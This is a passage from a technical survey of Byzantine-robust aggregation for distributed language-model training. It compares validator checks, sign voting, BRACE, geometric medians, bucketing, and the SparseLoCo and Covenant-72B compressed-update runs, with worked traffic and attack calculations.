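| Workers | Exchange of shards | Published values | Checking the equation directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 262 GB | 10 KB | 2.1 TB |
| 1,024 | 280 GB | 42 MB | 143 TB |

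The checks add almost no traffic, but the protocol needs extra computation and storage. Two validators out of 16 use an eighth of the computing power, whereas Krum's distances add only 0.0015% to a training step. Each replica also has to hash about 410 GB per step, counting what it sends and receives, which takes 100 processor cores about two seconds at 2 GB per second per core. Validators recompute gradients from the previous step, so every replica has to keep the previous parameters, which take up another 140 GB.

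The protocol adds little waiting. Gorbunov and colleagues run the random draw and the checks in the background while the workers compute their next gradients, which leaves two synchronisation points per step. But a false result can enter the model before anyone detects it, so training has to recover from the damage.

### Experiments on small models

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, each processing eight images per step. Without attacks, the final accuracy was 0.6% lower than with plain all-reduce when τ was small enough to clip almost half of the updates, and 0.1% higher when τ was large enough to clip almost none. The coordinate-wise median failed to converge even without an attack, probably because gradients from eight images are very noisy.

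Seven of the 16 workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step. The attacks included reversed gradients enlarged a thousandfold, wrong labels, inner-product manipulation and *A Little Is Enough*. With the smaller τ, the model needed one validator to recover from each attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two. Clipping does little against that attack because its updates are not longer than honest ones, so the damage continues until the validators find the attackers. Finding them usually took less than 150 steps.

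The rules that ran on a trusted server, including CenteredClip itself, failed against most of the attacks. These runs had no validators or bans, so the attackers stayed throughout. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of bans than about the choice of rule.

One validator was enough for either value of τ when only three workers were corrupted, or when seven attacked only every tenth step.

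The language-model test used ALBERT-large, which has only about 18 million parameters because its layers share their weights. The model trained on 16 cloud machines with one T4 GPU each. Without attacks, the protocol raised the training loss by at most 1.3%. With seven corrupted machines and one validator, some attacks raised the loss sharply, but recovery took much less time than training from scratch to the same loss would have taken.

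These runs left out *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step to coordinate. The runs therefore did not test the language model against the attacks that best evade robust rules.

A larger test, run once for each of two attacks, used 64 machines, 31 of them corrupted, with four validators. All 31 were banned within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150.

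CenteredClip itself took 0.36 to 0.94 seconds of each 28.6-second ALBERT step on eight CPU cores, depending on the number of passes, and less than 0.1 seconds on a GTX 1080 Ti. Stopping the passes early to save time lowered ResNet-18's accuracy. It would also interfere with the check, because the projections add up to zero only if CenteredClip has converged.

A model with 70 billion parameters is almost 4,000 times as large as ALBERT-large. The traffic formula should hold at that size, and so should the argument that d does not affect validators. The experiments do not show whether workers at that scale can reproduce each other's gradients.

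### Recomputing another worker's gradient

A validator needs the same data as its target. A company training on its own text can meet this requirement, but it rules out training on private data that stays with its owners. In that setting, honest updates also differ because the data differ, and Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that no method can then reach arbitrary accuracy if some workers are corrupted. Long mentions an alternative by Farhadkhani and colleagues that works without shared data, but it tolerates at most 9.09% corrupted workers, which again allows only one among 16.

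The recomputed gradient also has to match bit for bit, because changing a single bit changes the hash. Rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the GPU model, the software version and how a replica divides its work. The ALBERT machines all had the same type of GPU. With a mix of GPU types, honest workers could fail the comparison and be removed from the run.

Allowing a tolerance would avoid this, but hashes cannot show whether two gradients are close. The target could send the validator its full gradient, which is 140 GB for the large model. Or the validator could compare only the published distances and projections and accept small deviations. An attacker could then hide a shift as large as the tolerance. Rounding errors are normally much smaller than the noise between batches, so the attacker would still have far less room than under Krum or the median.

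Pseudo-gradients make the problem harder. To check one that covers 100 local steps, a validator has to repeat all 100 from the same parameters and optimizer state, and small rounding differences can grow over those steps. Long describes an ideal replacement for recomputation, a proof of correct computation that is much smaller than the gradient and takes much less compute to produce and check.

### A separate limit for each shard

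CenteredClip normally limits the pull of a whole update, but here it limits the pull on each shard separately. If every shard used the τ meant for a whole update, a corrupted worker could exert a pull of length τ on each of the n shards. These pulls are perpendicular, so they would have a combined length of τ√n, or 4τ with 16 workers.

A shard also has less noise than a whole update, so τ should be smaller. If the noise is spread evenly across the n shards, the noise in each shard has 1/√n of the total length, and the suitable limit is τ/√n. A corrupted worker's total pull is then τ, the same as without splitting. Splitting CenteredClip therefore doesn't weaken its protection in this case, and it also stops an attacker from concentrating its whole pull on one shard.

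Real noise differs between layers, so a single limit for all shards would give attackers extra room to distort the low-noise shards, as the chunked filter's single threshold did. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that choosing each shard's coordinates at random would even out the noise. However, sharded training software keeps neighbouring parameters together, so this would require reshuffling them.

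### Agora's trusted reducers

The largest of these runs avoided the problem by not letting outsiders aggregate. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model over the internet in May and June 2026. Outside contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, and each machine held a copy of one stage.

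Every 20 steps, the copies of a stage averaged 5% of their parameters. Pluralis's own machines computed all the averages, a role called reducer, while contributors only sent their values and received the results. In a typical middle stage, four Pluralis machines computed the averages for themselves and 12 contributors. Contributors left the run 607 times in 40 days. Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason for not using contributors as reducers, since one that left halfway through would leave its share of the parameters without an average.

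The arrangement also prevents contributors from falsifying a result, but they can still send false parameters. The reducers average the parameters, weighting them by the number of samples each machine has processed, which does nothing to limit the effect of false ones. The main protection is a central service that checks that each new machine runs an unmodified version of the software and can later refuse to renew its credentials. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest instead counting a newcomer's gradients only after it passes a number of random checks.

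Validators would be hard to add to Agora. No contributor has the whole model, so a validator could repeat only one stage's work and would need the exact inputs received by the contributor it was checking. It would also need that contributor's exact parameters, because copies of the same stage diverge between averaging steps.

A robust rule would be much easier to add, because the reducers already receive every machine's values separately, in blocks of 2 MB. For 16 machines, a reducer would need to hold only 32 MB at a time to take a median instead of an average.

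Relying on trusted reducers concentrates the traffic on those machines. If four of the 16 replicas in the 70-billion-parameter example did all the aggregation, each would receive 630 GB per exchange instead of 262 GB, which would take 13 seconds instead of 5 over a 400 Gb/s link. Agora keeps this traffic manageable by averaging few parameters at infrequent intervals.

Agora also shows that gradient sizes can differ across a model, since its last stage had consistently larger gradients than the others. Each stage clips its own gradients, because comparing lengths across stages would make them wait for each other. The usual limit of 1 in all seven stages would have allowed a combined length of √7, or about 2.6. Avraham and colleagues therefore set the limit to 1/√7, about 0.38, and doubled it for the last stage, which allows a combined length of about 1.2. CenteredClip would need a similar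 adjustment for each shard, based on measurements of the noise between honest workers.

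## Robust rules that need only sums

Some robust rules keep the ordinary all-reduce but have workers add votes, counts, group averages or weighted updates instead of gradients. The ring still hides each worker's contribution, so these rules depend on each worker adding only what the rule allows.

### Voting on signs

In sign voting, each worker sends +1 for each coordinate where its gradient is positive and −1 where it is negative. The ring adds the votes, and each parameter moves by a fixed step against the sign of its total. A corrupted worker has one vote per coordinate, however large its numbers are. In the example with five workers and a corrupted update of (−9, −18), both totals are 4 − 1 = 3.

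*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method with a central server that collects the votes and returns the majority decision, so messages in both directions contain one bit per parameter.

A ring needs more than one bit because a partial count can be any number from 0 to n, the number of workers. In *Lion Cub*, Ishikawa, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2024) give the requirement as log₂(n) + 1 bits, which is 5 bits for 16 workers and 11 for 1,024. In practice, most software would use 8-bit integers, which can hold a signed total for up to 127 workers.

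Workers can also exchange votes through an all-to-all, where each worker receives everyone's one-bit votes for its own shard, counts them and sends back one bit per parameter. The table compares the options for the 70-billion-parameter model with 16 workers.

| Exchange | Bits per parameter, out and back | Traffic per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 16-bit gradients | 16 + 16 | 262 GB |
| Ring, votes as 8-bit integers | 8 + 8 | 131 GB |
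| Ring, 5-bit counts and a 1-bit result | 5 + 1 | 49 GB |
| All-to-all, 1-bit votes and a 1-bit result | 1 + 1 | 16 GB |

Even for a rule that needs only sums, the ring is not the most efficient exchange, though Ishikawa and colleagues expect it to be when delays per message matter more than bandwidth or when there are very many workers. Packing and unpacking single bits also takes time, and in one of their tests on two machines it took more time than the smaller messages saved.

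In a fully sharded run, only the outgoing traffic shrinks, because the second phase carries parameters instead of votes.

### How far one vote each protects training

Bernstein and colleagues prove that training converges if fewer than half the workers are corrupted, but only for "blind" attackers, which may multiply their gradients by any vector chosen before they see the gradient. These include workers that reverse their gradients, enlarge them or randomise the signs. In an experiment with seven machines training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the model still learned when three of them reversed every sign, although stable training required a lower learning rate.

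Byzantine workers can choose their votes after seeing the gradients. When n is odd, the majority vote is the sign of the coordinate-wise median, so an attack that moves the median past zero also flips the vote. In the earlier example, where a worker's noise is four times as long as the gradient, each honest worker votes correctly in about 60% of coordinates if the gradient has equal size in every coordinate.

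| Three of 16 workers | Coordinates where the vote is right |
|---|---|
| Behave honestly | 78% |
| Reverse their own noisy signs | about 69% |
| Know the true signs and vote against them | 46% |

In the last row the vote is wrong more often than right, and training moves uphill.

### What signs lose in training quality

Signs discard the size of each gradient, which matters when the noise is skewed. Bernstein and colleagues describe a gradient that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 4.1, but 90% of the votes are negative, so the parameter moves the wrong way. They found that an image classifier's gradients were close to symmetric. Rare words in language data could produce skewed gradients like this, as they do for the median.

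*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) compared Adam with Signum, which uses the sign of a running average of gradients, on a language model with 160 million parameters. Signum closed 96% of the perplexity gap between gradient descent with momentum and Adam, but Adam reached Signum's perplexity with only three-quarters of the training budget.

Voting adds a second loss because each worker reduces its own noisy update to signs before the updates are averaged. Ishikawa and colleagues measured this with Lion, an optimizer that already reduces its final update to signs. A GPT model reached a validation loss of 2.94 when the workers exchanged 32-bit numbers and 3.22 when they exchanged one-bit votes.

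Ties cause some of the trouble, because a one-bit result cannot represent them. With four workers, the vote was tied for 37% of the parameters, and with eight workers, for 27%. Training diverged until Ishikawa and colleagues counted ties as +1 and −1 on alternating steps.

Ishikawa and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by letting each worker send a whole number from −15 to 15, reaching a validation loss of 2.97. Each worker scales its values by their average size, so a coordinate of average size gets about 7.5 and larger ones are capped at 15. A corrupted worker could send 15 for every coordinate, but that is only about twice an average-sized vote, so its influence stays limited. They did not test corrupted workers.

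In *SignMuon*, Mishra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 1.56 billion parameters with sign voting on eight GPUs. In their version, each worker first applies the Muon optimizer's matrix transformation to its own momentum, then votes with the signs of the result. This method reached a lower loss than three other sign-based methods in all nine comparisons. The runs lasted 30 minutes and included no optimizer without signs, so they don't show how much voting worsens the loss at that size.

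### BRACE

BRACE, the ring method of Fang and colleagues, adds a threshold λ to sign voting. The workers take signs, the ring adds them, and the worker that completes each piece applies

output = +1 if the total exceeds λ, and −1 otherwise

The second phase of the ring then distributes these one-bit results. If a value in the first phase takes m bits, each worker sends

d(n − 1)(m + 1)/n bits

compared with 2md(n − 1)/n for an ordinary ring. With m = 5, this is the 49 GB in the table above. Fang and colleagues describe the traffic per worker as independent of n, which is nearly true, since m only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

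They tested BRACE with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and λ = 5. The clients held different mixtures of data and trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST for 300 rounds and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 500. On Fashion-MNIST, the test error was 19% both without an attack and under label flipping, random noise, Min-Max, Min-Sum and attacks designed against Krum and the trimmed mean. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10, in percent.

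| Attack | Averaging | Krum | Median | signSGD | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 26 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Random noise | 89 | 27 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Designed for Krum | 25 | 62 | 29 | 26 | 24 |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 42 | 29 | 44 | 38 | 25 |
| Min-Max | 37 | 29 | 31 | 26 | 24 |
| Adaptive | 39 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 26 |

A backdoor attack succeeded 89% of the time against averaging and 2% against BRACE. On Fashion-MNIST, BRACE withstood up to 40% malicious clients and failed at 45%.

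BRACE differs from signSGD only in its threshold, so the threshold must account for the gap between 38% and 25%. Fang and colleagues explain that the threshold requires wider agreement among clients. But in their formula, only an output of +1 requires it. With 100 clients and λ = 5, the output is +1 only if at least 53 clients vote +1, but 48 votes for −1 are enough to make it −1. If the votes in some coordinate are coin flips, the output is −1 in 69% of steps and the parameter drifts steadily upward. An attacker who always votes −1 would benefit from the same imbalance.

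The convergence proof has a related problem. As printed, it assumes that the total exceeds λ more than half the time in every coordinate. This assumption would fail in any coordinate where the true gradient is negative. The experiments therefore support BRACE better than the theorem does, but they cover only small image classifiers.

### Adding more than one vote

BRACE relies on malicious clients carrying out the ring's steps faithfully. If they don't, one worker can cast many votes.

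Suppose 16 workers vote in a ring and the ninth worker to handle some piece is corrupted. The eight workers before it all voted +1, so it receives a total of 8 and should pass on 7 or 9. It passes on −9 instead. The remaining seven workers vote +1, so the final total is −2 and the output is −1, although all 15 honest workers voted +1.

Checking the range of the totals does not help, because nine workers can legitimately produce −9. The attack works at any position from the ninth to the sixteenth. Each piece starts at a different worker, so every worker occupies each position for one piece. One corrupted worker can therefore set the sign of half the model's parameters while sending only totals within the valid range.

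An all-to-all of one-bit votes prevents this, since a message with one bit per parameter can't carry a second vote. A corrupted worker can still send false results for its own shard, but that shard contains a sixteenth of the parameters instead of half.

### The median by repeated counting

Sign voting determines whether the median is above or below zero. Repeating the vote with other trial values in place of zero locates the median. Suppose five workers have the values 1, 2, 5, 6 and 6, on a scale from 0 to 7.

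| Round | Question | Count | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many values are below 4? | 2 | The median is 4 to 7 |
| 2 | How many values are below 6? | 3 | The median is 4 or 5 |
| 3 | How many values are below 5? | 2 | The median is 5 |

Each round halves the interval, so three-bit values take three rounds and 16-bit values take 16. The search can run on all coordinates in parallel, with a separate trial value for each. After each round, the workers need to receive only one bit per parameter, which indicates which half to keep.

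With 16 workers, a round takes 5 bits per parameter for the counts and 1 for the result, or 49 GB per worker, so sixteen rounds take about 790 GB. If both phases send the counts as ordinary 8-bit integers, the total rises to 2.1 TB, the same as sending every update to every worker. The all-to-all scheme takes 262 GB because it sends each 16-bit value once and returns a 16-bit median.

Counting takes 16 × (b + 1) bits per parameter for counts of b bits, and b grows with the number of workers. The all-to-all always takes 32 bits, so adding workers makes the comparison worse for counting. Stopping after five rounds would reduce counting's traffic to 30 bits, but five rounds distinguish only 32 levels. Counting saves a little memory because no worker has to store other workers' values, but the saving is small because the all-to-all can already process the median one layer at a time.

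Counting is more useful when the workers must not reveal their gradients. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compute an approximate median among up to a million participants. Each participant compares its values with the trial values and splits every resulting bit into random-looking shares, one for each member of a small committee. Committees arranged in a tree add up the shares, and the top committee reveals only the total, with random noise added for privacy.

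Giskard also prevents double voting. Before adding a vote b to a count, the committee jointly computes b(1 − b) from the shares. The result is zero only if b is 0 or 1, and the committee replaces any other vote with 0. Each corrupted participant can change a count by at most one, even if it answers inconsistently from round to round. The protocol works as long as fewer than a quarter of participants are corrupted.

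This protection requires far too much communication for a large model. Touat and colleagues calculate that finding the median of a single number in ten rounds, with 10% of participants corrupted, requires the busiest participant to send and receive 392 GB with 1,000 participants and about 2 TB with a million. They ran their accuracy tests on small image models without the cryptography.

### Averages within groups

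Groups of workers can add their updates in the ordinary way, and a robust rule then compares the group averages. When the rule is a median, statisticians call this the median of means. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* applied it to gradients in 2017, using a geometric median across the groups. In DETOX, Rajput and colleagues use the same two stages after a majority vote.

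Suppose 64 workers form eight groups of eight, with one group at each site. A reduce-scatter within each site leaves each worker with a shard containing one eighth of the coordinates of its group's sum. Workers with corresponding shards at different sites then exchange pieces of them in an all-to-all. The table gives the load before the results are sent back.

| | 64 separate workers | Eight groups |
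|---|---|---|
| Data leaving each site | 980 GB | 123 GB |
| Versions of a shard held by each worker | 64, or 140 GB | 8, or 17.5 GB |
| Pairs to compare in Krum | 2,016 | 28 |

Each worker's total traffic for the exchange stays at 276 GB, but the part that leaves the site falls from 245 GB to 31 GB.

One corrupted worker controls its whole group's average, so the damage depends on how the corrupted workers are spread across groups. The next table shows how far three corrupted workers can push the median in each coordinate, where σ is the noise of one worker's update.

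| Arrangement | Corrupted inputs to the median | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate workers | 3 of 64 | 0.06σ |
| Eight groups, all three in one group | 1 of 8 | 0.06σ |
| Eight groups, three different groups | 3 of 8 | 0.29σ |

Averaging eight updates divides their noise by √8, so an attacker can hide only smaller shifts in it. This compensates for the smaller number of inputs when the corrupted workers share a group, but not when they are spread out. Four corrupted workers in four different groups would make half the inputs bad, and then no rule works, whereas a median over 64 separate workers tolerates up to 31 corrupted ones. Grouping by site is therefore a sensible defence against an attacker who captures a site, but a poor one against scattered faults.

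Krum gains more from grouping because it returns a single input with all its noise. If three corrupted workers are in one group, the largest shift that Krum accepts falls from 1.03σ to 0.35σ. If they are in three different groups, Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 fails, because n = 8 and f = 3.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, form new random groups at every step. Their method is designed for workers with different data, where ordinary robust rules can fail even if every update looks genuine. In their mimic attack, corrupted workers copy one honest worker, so the rule gives that worker's data too much weight. With five of 25 workers copying, accuracy on MNIST fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, but was 93% with plain averaging.

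Averaging gradients within random groups of s workers divides the variance between the aggregation rule's inputs by s, but it can also multiply the corrupted fraction by s. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest s that the rule can tolerate. With three corrupted workers out of 64, their formula allows groups of five for Krum and ten for the median.

Redrawing the groups at every step still leaves the risk of an unlucky draw. Four corrupted workers out of 64 land in four different groups of eight in 45% of draws, which gives them half the inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* adds that some draws put similar workers together and barely reduce the differences between groups, and attackers can concentrate their efforts on those steps. Random groups also mix workers from different sites, which loses most of the saving in long-distance traffic.

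### The geometric median by weighted sums

Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median repeatedly computes a weighted average, and a weighted average needs only sums. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use this to compute it without revealing any worker's update. In each pass, all workers know the current guess v, and worker i computes its own weight

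wᵢ = 1 / max(ν, ‖v − xᵢ‖)

where ν is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One all-reduce adds up the weighted updates wᵢxᵢ and the weights wᵢ, and dividing the first sum by the second gives the next guess.

Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes give a good approximation, and used three in training. For 16 workers and 70 billion parameters, three passes move about 790 GB per worker, which takes 16 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link. The sharded scheme exchanges 262 GB once and can then run any number of passes on the 120 pairwise distances. Weighted sums are therefore worth the extra traffic only when privacy or fixed software rules out an all-to-all.

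In experiments with a next-character model of Shakespeare and two classifiers of handwritten characters, the models kept learning under the method when corrupted devices sent updates designed to reverse the average, whereas ordinary averaging usually diverged. When the corrupted devices instead trained on reversed text or negative images, the method helped a linear classifier but did little better than averaging for the neural networks.

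All of this relies on each worker reporting its own weight honestly. In the five-worker example, with v at the geometric median (0.93, 1.92), the corrupted worker's correct weight is 0.045, and the four honest workers' weights total about 17. If the corrupted worker reports a weight of 1,000 instead, the next guess is (−8.8, −17.7), which is very close to its own update.

Pillutla and colleagues' guarantee allows corrupted devices to train on bad data or send any update, but assumes that they compute their weights correctly and keep the same update in every pass. Without this assumption, they point out, no method built only from calls to a secure average can be robust, because each call is linear and one false input can move its result anywhere. They suggest secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that run only approved code, as one way to enforce honest weights.

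## Gathering compressed updates whole

If updates are small enough, every worker can download all the other workers' updates and run any robust rule itself. One-bit votes shrink a 16-bit update only sixteenfold, but recent systems for training over the internet shrink updates more than a hundredfold and exchange them only once every few dozen steps. In one such run, unvetted participants trained a language model with 72 billion parameters.

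### SparseLoCo

That run used SparseLoCo, a method that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Each worker trains alone for some number of steps and computes its pseudo-gradient Δ. It also keeps a buffer e, which is as long as the model, and performs three operations:

e ← βe + Δ

s = the largest entries of e, rounded to a few bits

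e ← e − s

The worker sends only s. Whatever it leaves out stays in the buffer and carries over to the next exchange, a technique known as error feedback. With β = 0.95, if a parameter changes by 1 in every exchange, its value in the buffer grows from 1 to 1.95, 2.85 and 3.71. If 3.71 is the first of these values to rank among the largest in the buffer, the worker sends it in the fourth exchange.

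The worker picks the largest entries separately in each chunk of 4,096 parameters, so a position takes only 12 bits. Each value takes two bits, which select one of four levels from a table the worker sends for each weight matrix.

Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers that exchanged updates every 15 steps. Sending 3% of the entries gave a validation loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training with an exchange at every step. DiLoCo, an older method that sends whole pseudo-gradients, reached 2.76 even with messages 30 times as large. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the buffer replaces the momentum that DiLoCo applies after averaging.

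### Sparse updates in a ring

Different workers choose different positions, so the sum of several sparse updates has more non-zero entries than any one of them. Suppose each of 20 workers keeps one entry in 64 and the positions are independent. The sum then has non-zero values in 27% of the coordinates, 17 times as many as one update. In a ring that added the sparse pieces along the way, each worker would send 0.39 entries per parameter, compared with 0.30 if it passed on every update unchanged.

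A ring would also have to convert the two-bit values to ordinary numbers before adding them, because the same two bits stand for different numbers in different workers' tables. The sums would then no longer fit in two bits.

SparseLoCo therefore uses an all-gather. Sarfi and colleagues mention summing overlapping entries in transit as a possible improvement, which would help if the workers chose mostly the same positions.

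If compression shrinks each update by a factor of c, gathering all n updates takes less traffic than a ring all-reduce of the uncompressed updates as long as n is below 2c.

### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report on the 72-billion-parameter run. A worker here is one peer, usually a machine with eight B200 GPUs. The peers exchanged updates every 30 steps and kept 64 of every 4,096 values, each with a two-bit value and a 12-bit position. One peer's update therefore takes

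72 billion × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 2 GB

An uncompressed update with 32-bit numbers takes 288 GB, 146 times as much. The next table gives the download for each of 20 peers.

| Exchange | Received by each peer |
|---|---|
| All compressed updates, gathered whole | 37 GB |
| Ring all-reduce, 32-bit numbers | 547 GB |
| All 32-bit updates, gathered whole | 5.5 TB |

At this compression, gathering takes less traffic than a ring of 32-bit numbers for up to about 290 peers, and less than a ring of 8-bit numbers for up to about 70. The run stayed well below both limits, with a mean of 24.4 peers submitting updates. A mean of 16.9 peers had their updates averaged, out of a maximum of 20.

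Each peer uploaded its update to its own cloud storage, and the others downloaded it from there instead of connecting to the peer directly. Lidin and colleagues report that with 20 peers, each exchange took 70 seconds and followed 20 minutes of computation, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. For comparison, they cite INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet with a 10-billion-parameter model. It used an 8-bit all-reduce every 100 steps, and each exchange took 8.3 minutes after 38 minutes of computation, so its GPUs were computing 82.1% of the time.

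The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the stated bandwidth limits of 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up per node, because downloading 37 GB over one such link takes about ten minutes. If each of a peer's eight GPUs had its own 500 Mb/s allowance, the download would take 75 seconds, which roughly matches. Receiving 37 GB in 70 seconds requires more than 4 Gb/s, much faster than a typical home connection.

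The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text.

Every peer receives every update, so peers don't have to trust each other to aggregate shards correctly, and no company has to supply trusted reducers, as one does in Agora. The peers only need to agree on which updates to include and run the same calculation on them.

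### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Covenant-72B did not use a median or a distance-based rule. It relied mainly on Gauntlet, a system that tests whether an update improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, where they used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A machine called a validator takes a peer's update Δ, applies a small multiple a of it to the current model θ, and measures the change in the loss L on some randomly chosen text D:

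score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − aΔ, D)

The score is positive for a useful update and negative for a reversed gradient. Scores vary a lot between exchanges, so the validator uses them only to rank the peers it has just tested. It feeds the ranks into a rating system designed for multiplayer games to build a long-term rating for each peer.

A peer could earn a good score by copying someone else's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own portion of the data and checks whether the peer's update lowers the loss more on that portion than on other text. Over many exchanges, an honest peer usually passes this check, while a copier passes about half the time. The validator also runs quick checks for late or malformed updates and for peers whose copy of the model has drifted from the validator's copy.

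The loss test catches attacks that distance rules miss, because an update can lie close to the honest ones and still make the model worse. But the test requires running the model, so the validator tests only a sample of updates. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it tested five updates per exchange while 15 entered the average, so at least ten were included based on the earlier ratings of the peers that sent them. A peer could send honest updates until it had a high rating and then send a harmful one.

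Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also the risk of malicious behaviour that the scores never detect. For example, an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text but also plants a backdoor would get a good score, since random text is unlikely to contain the backdoor's hidden trigger.

The system also concentrates trust in the validators. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most money at stake chose which peers to include.

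### Scaling to the median norm

Covenant-72B also scaled each update relative to the median length, or norm, of all submitted updates. If four updates have lengths of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1 and a fifth has a length of 1,000, the median is 1, and scaling shortens the fifth to 1. This prevents the attack that makes plain averaging unsafe, in which one peer dominates the average by submitting an enormous vector.

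Scaling does not protect against an update of normal length that points in a harmful direction. In the earlier example of 16 workers, three of them corrupted, the noise in one update is four times as long as the true gradient, so an honest update is about 4.1 times as long as the gradient. The three corrupted workers can send reversed gradients of that length, which reduces the average to 4% of the true gradient. The bias is 0.96 times the gradient's length, a little less than the 1.2 that the coordinate-wise median allows.

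Covenant-72B's updates are probably less noisy than this, because each one covers about 12 million tokens. If the noise only had the same norm as the gradient, the same attack would leave 55% of the gradient. The loss test should also give a reversed gradient a poor score whenever the validator samples it.

A peer could instead put the whole permitted length into one parameter. A normal update has 1.1 billion non-zero entries, so a single entry with the same length as the whole update can be about 33,500 times the typical size. In ordinary training, Adam would shrink such a spike because it runs after aggregation. In SparseLoCo, Adam runs only during the local steps and the peers subtract the averaged updates directly from the model, so only the averaging shrinks the spike.

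### Why sparsity breaks the median

With every update available, the peers could in principle compute a median instead of an average. But most workers send nothing for any given coordinate, and a missing value counts as zero. In the next table, five honest workers each send only their largest entry.

| Worker | Full update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, 3) | (5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 5, 3) | (0, 5, 0) |
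| 3 | (3, 4, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |
| 4 | (5, 3, 4) | (5, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (4, 5, 3) | (0, 5, 0) |
| Median | (4, 4, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | (4.2, 4.2, 3.6) | (2, 2, 1) |

The average of the sparse updates still points in a useful direction, but their median is zero and the model learns nothing.

With Covenant-72B's compression and 20 peers, a coordinate's median can differ from zero only if at least ten peers choose that coordinate. If peers chose coordinates independently, fewer than one coordinate in the whole model would have a nonzero median on average. A trimmed mean that removes three values from each end is nonzero only if at least four peers send values with the same sign, which would happen in at most one coordinate in 4,000. Real peers' choices overlap more, because some parameters matter to all of them, but both rules would still discard most of the update.

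If the median were taken over only the values sent, a corrupted peer would be the only sender for most of the coordinates it chose, so its value would be the median there.

Krum fails differently. If two updates have no positions in common, the squared distance between them is the sum of their squared lengths. Two honest updates of length 1 are therefore at squared distance 2, while an update of almost zero length is at squared distance of about 1 from each of them. Krum selects the nearly empty update because its distances are smaller, so one peer that sends almost nothing can stall training.

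### A mask shared by all workers

The median works again if all workers send the same coordinates. If the five workers in the table all send only their first entry, the values are 5, 4, 3, 5 and 4, and the median is 4. The updates can also go through an ordinary ring or an all-to-all again, because the entries line up.

Data and Diggavi proposed an early version of this remedy, in which the server chooses the same k random coordinates for all workers, so that their spectral filter processes vectors of length k. When workers choose their own random coordinates, the non-zero values are spread over all d coordinates, which increases the filter's error. *FedREP* (2023) instead lets each worker propose some of its largest coordinates, and all workers then send values for the agreed set.

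Sharing the mask also reduces the noise that can conceal an attack. After keeping a random k of d coordinates, a worker normally multiplies them by α = d/k so that the result is correct on average. This adds an error whose squared length is α − 1 times that of the gradient, so with α = 64 the error is 7.9 times as long as the gradient. Workers with identical gradients would therefore send messages that differ by about this much if they chose separate masks, but would send identical messages if they shared one.

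In the example with noise four times as long as the gradient, separate masks increase each worker's deviation from the true gradient to 33 times the gradient's length, so a hidden shift half as long as the deviation is 16.5 times as long as the gradient. A shared mask scales up the gradient's remaining entries and their noise equally, so the shift is only twice as long as the masked gradient, the same ratio as without compression.

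RoSDHB, a method by Gupta and colleagues, combines a shared random mask with momentum. At each step, the server draws a mask of k of the d coordinates, and each of the n workers sends its gradient at those coordinates. The server multiplies the values by d/k and uses them to update a momentum average that it keeps for each worker. It then applies a robust rule to the n averages, which have values at every coordinate covered by a recent mask.

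They prove that the expected squared length of the true gradient, averaged over all T steps of training, is at most of order

α / (T(1 − κB²)) + κG² / (1 − κB²)

Here κ measures the rule's robustness, and G and B describe how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their data. The first term shrinks as training continues, although 64-fold compression may require 64 times as many steps. The second term is the permanent error attackers can cause, and it does not depend on compression.

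The proof assumes a very small learning rate and exact gradients over each worker's whole dataset. With 64-fold compression, the proof's settings mean that momentum averages over at least 124,000 steps, while Covenant-72B had only about 5,500 exchanges in total.

The experiments used more practical settings, with ten honest workers, a trimmed mean and small image classifiers. They compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a 2024 method in which each worker chooses its own mask. Under the inner-product attack with one or three corrupted workers, RoSDHB reached more than 92.5% accuracy on MNIST when it sent at most a tenth of the coordinates, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. The two methods also use momentum differently, so the mask may not account for the whole gap. Stronger compression made RoSDHB more sensitive to corrupted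 workers, as the bound predicts when B is above zero.

### Random masks and large entries

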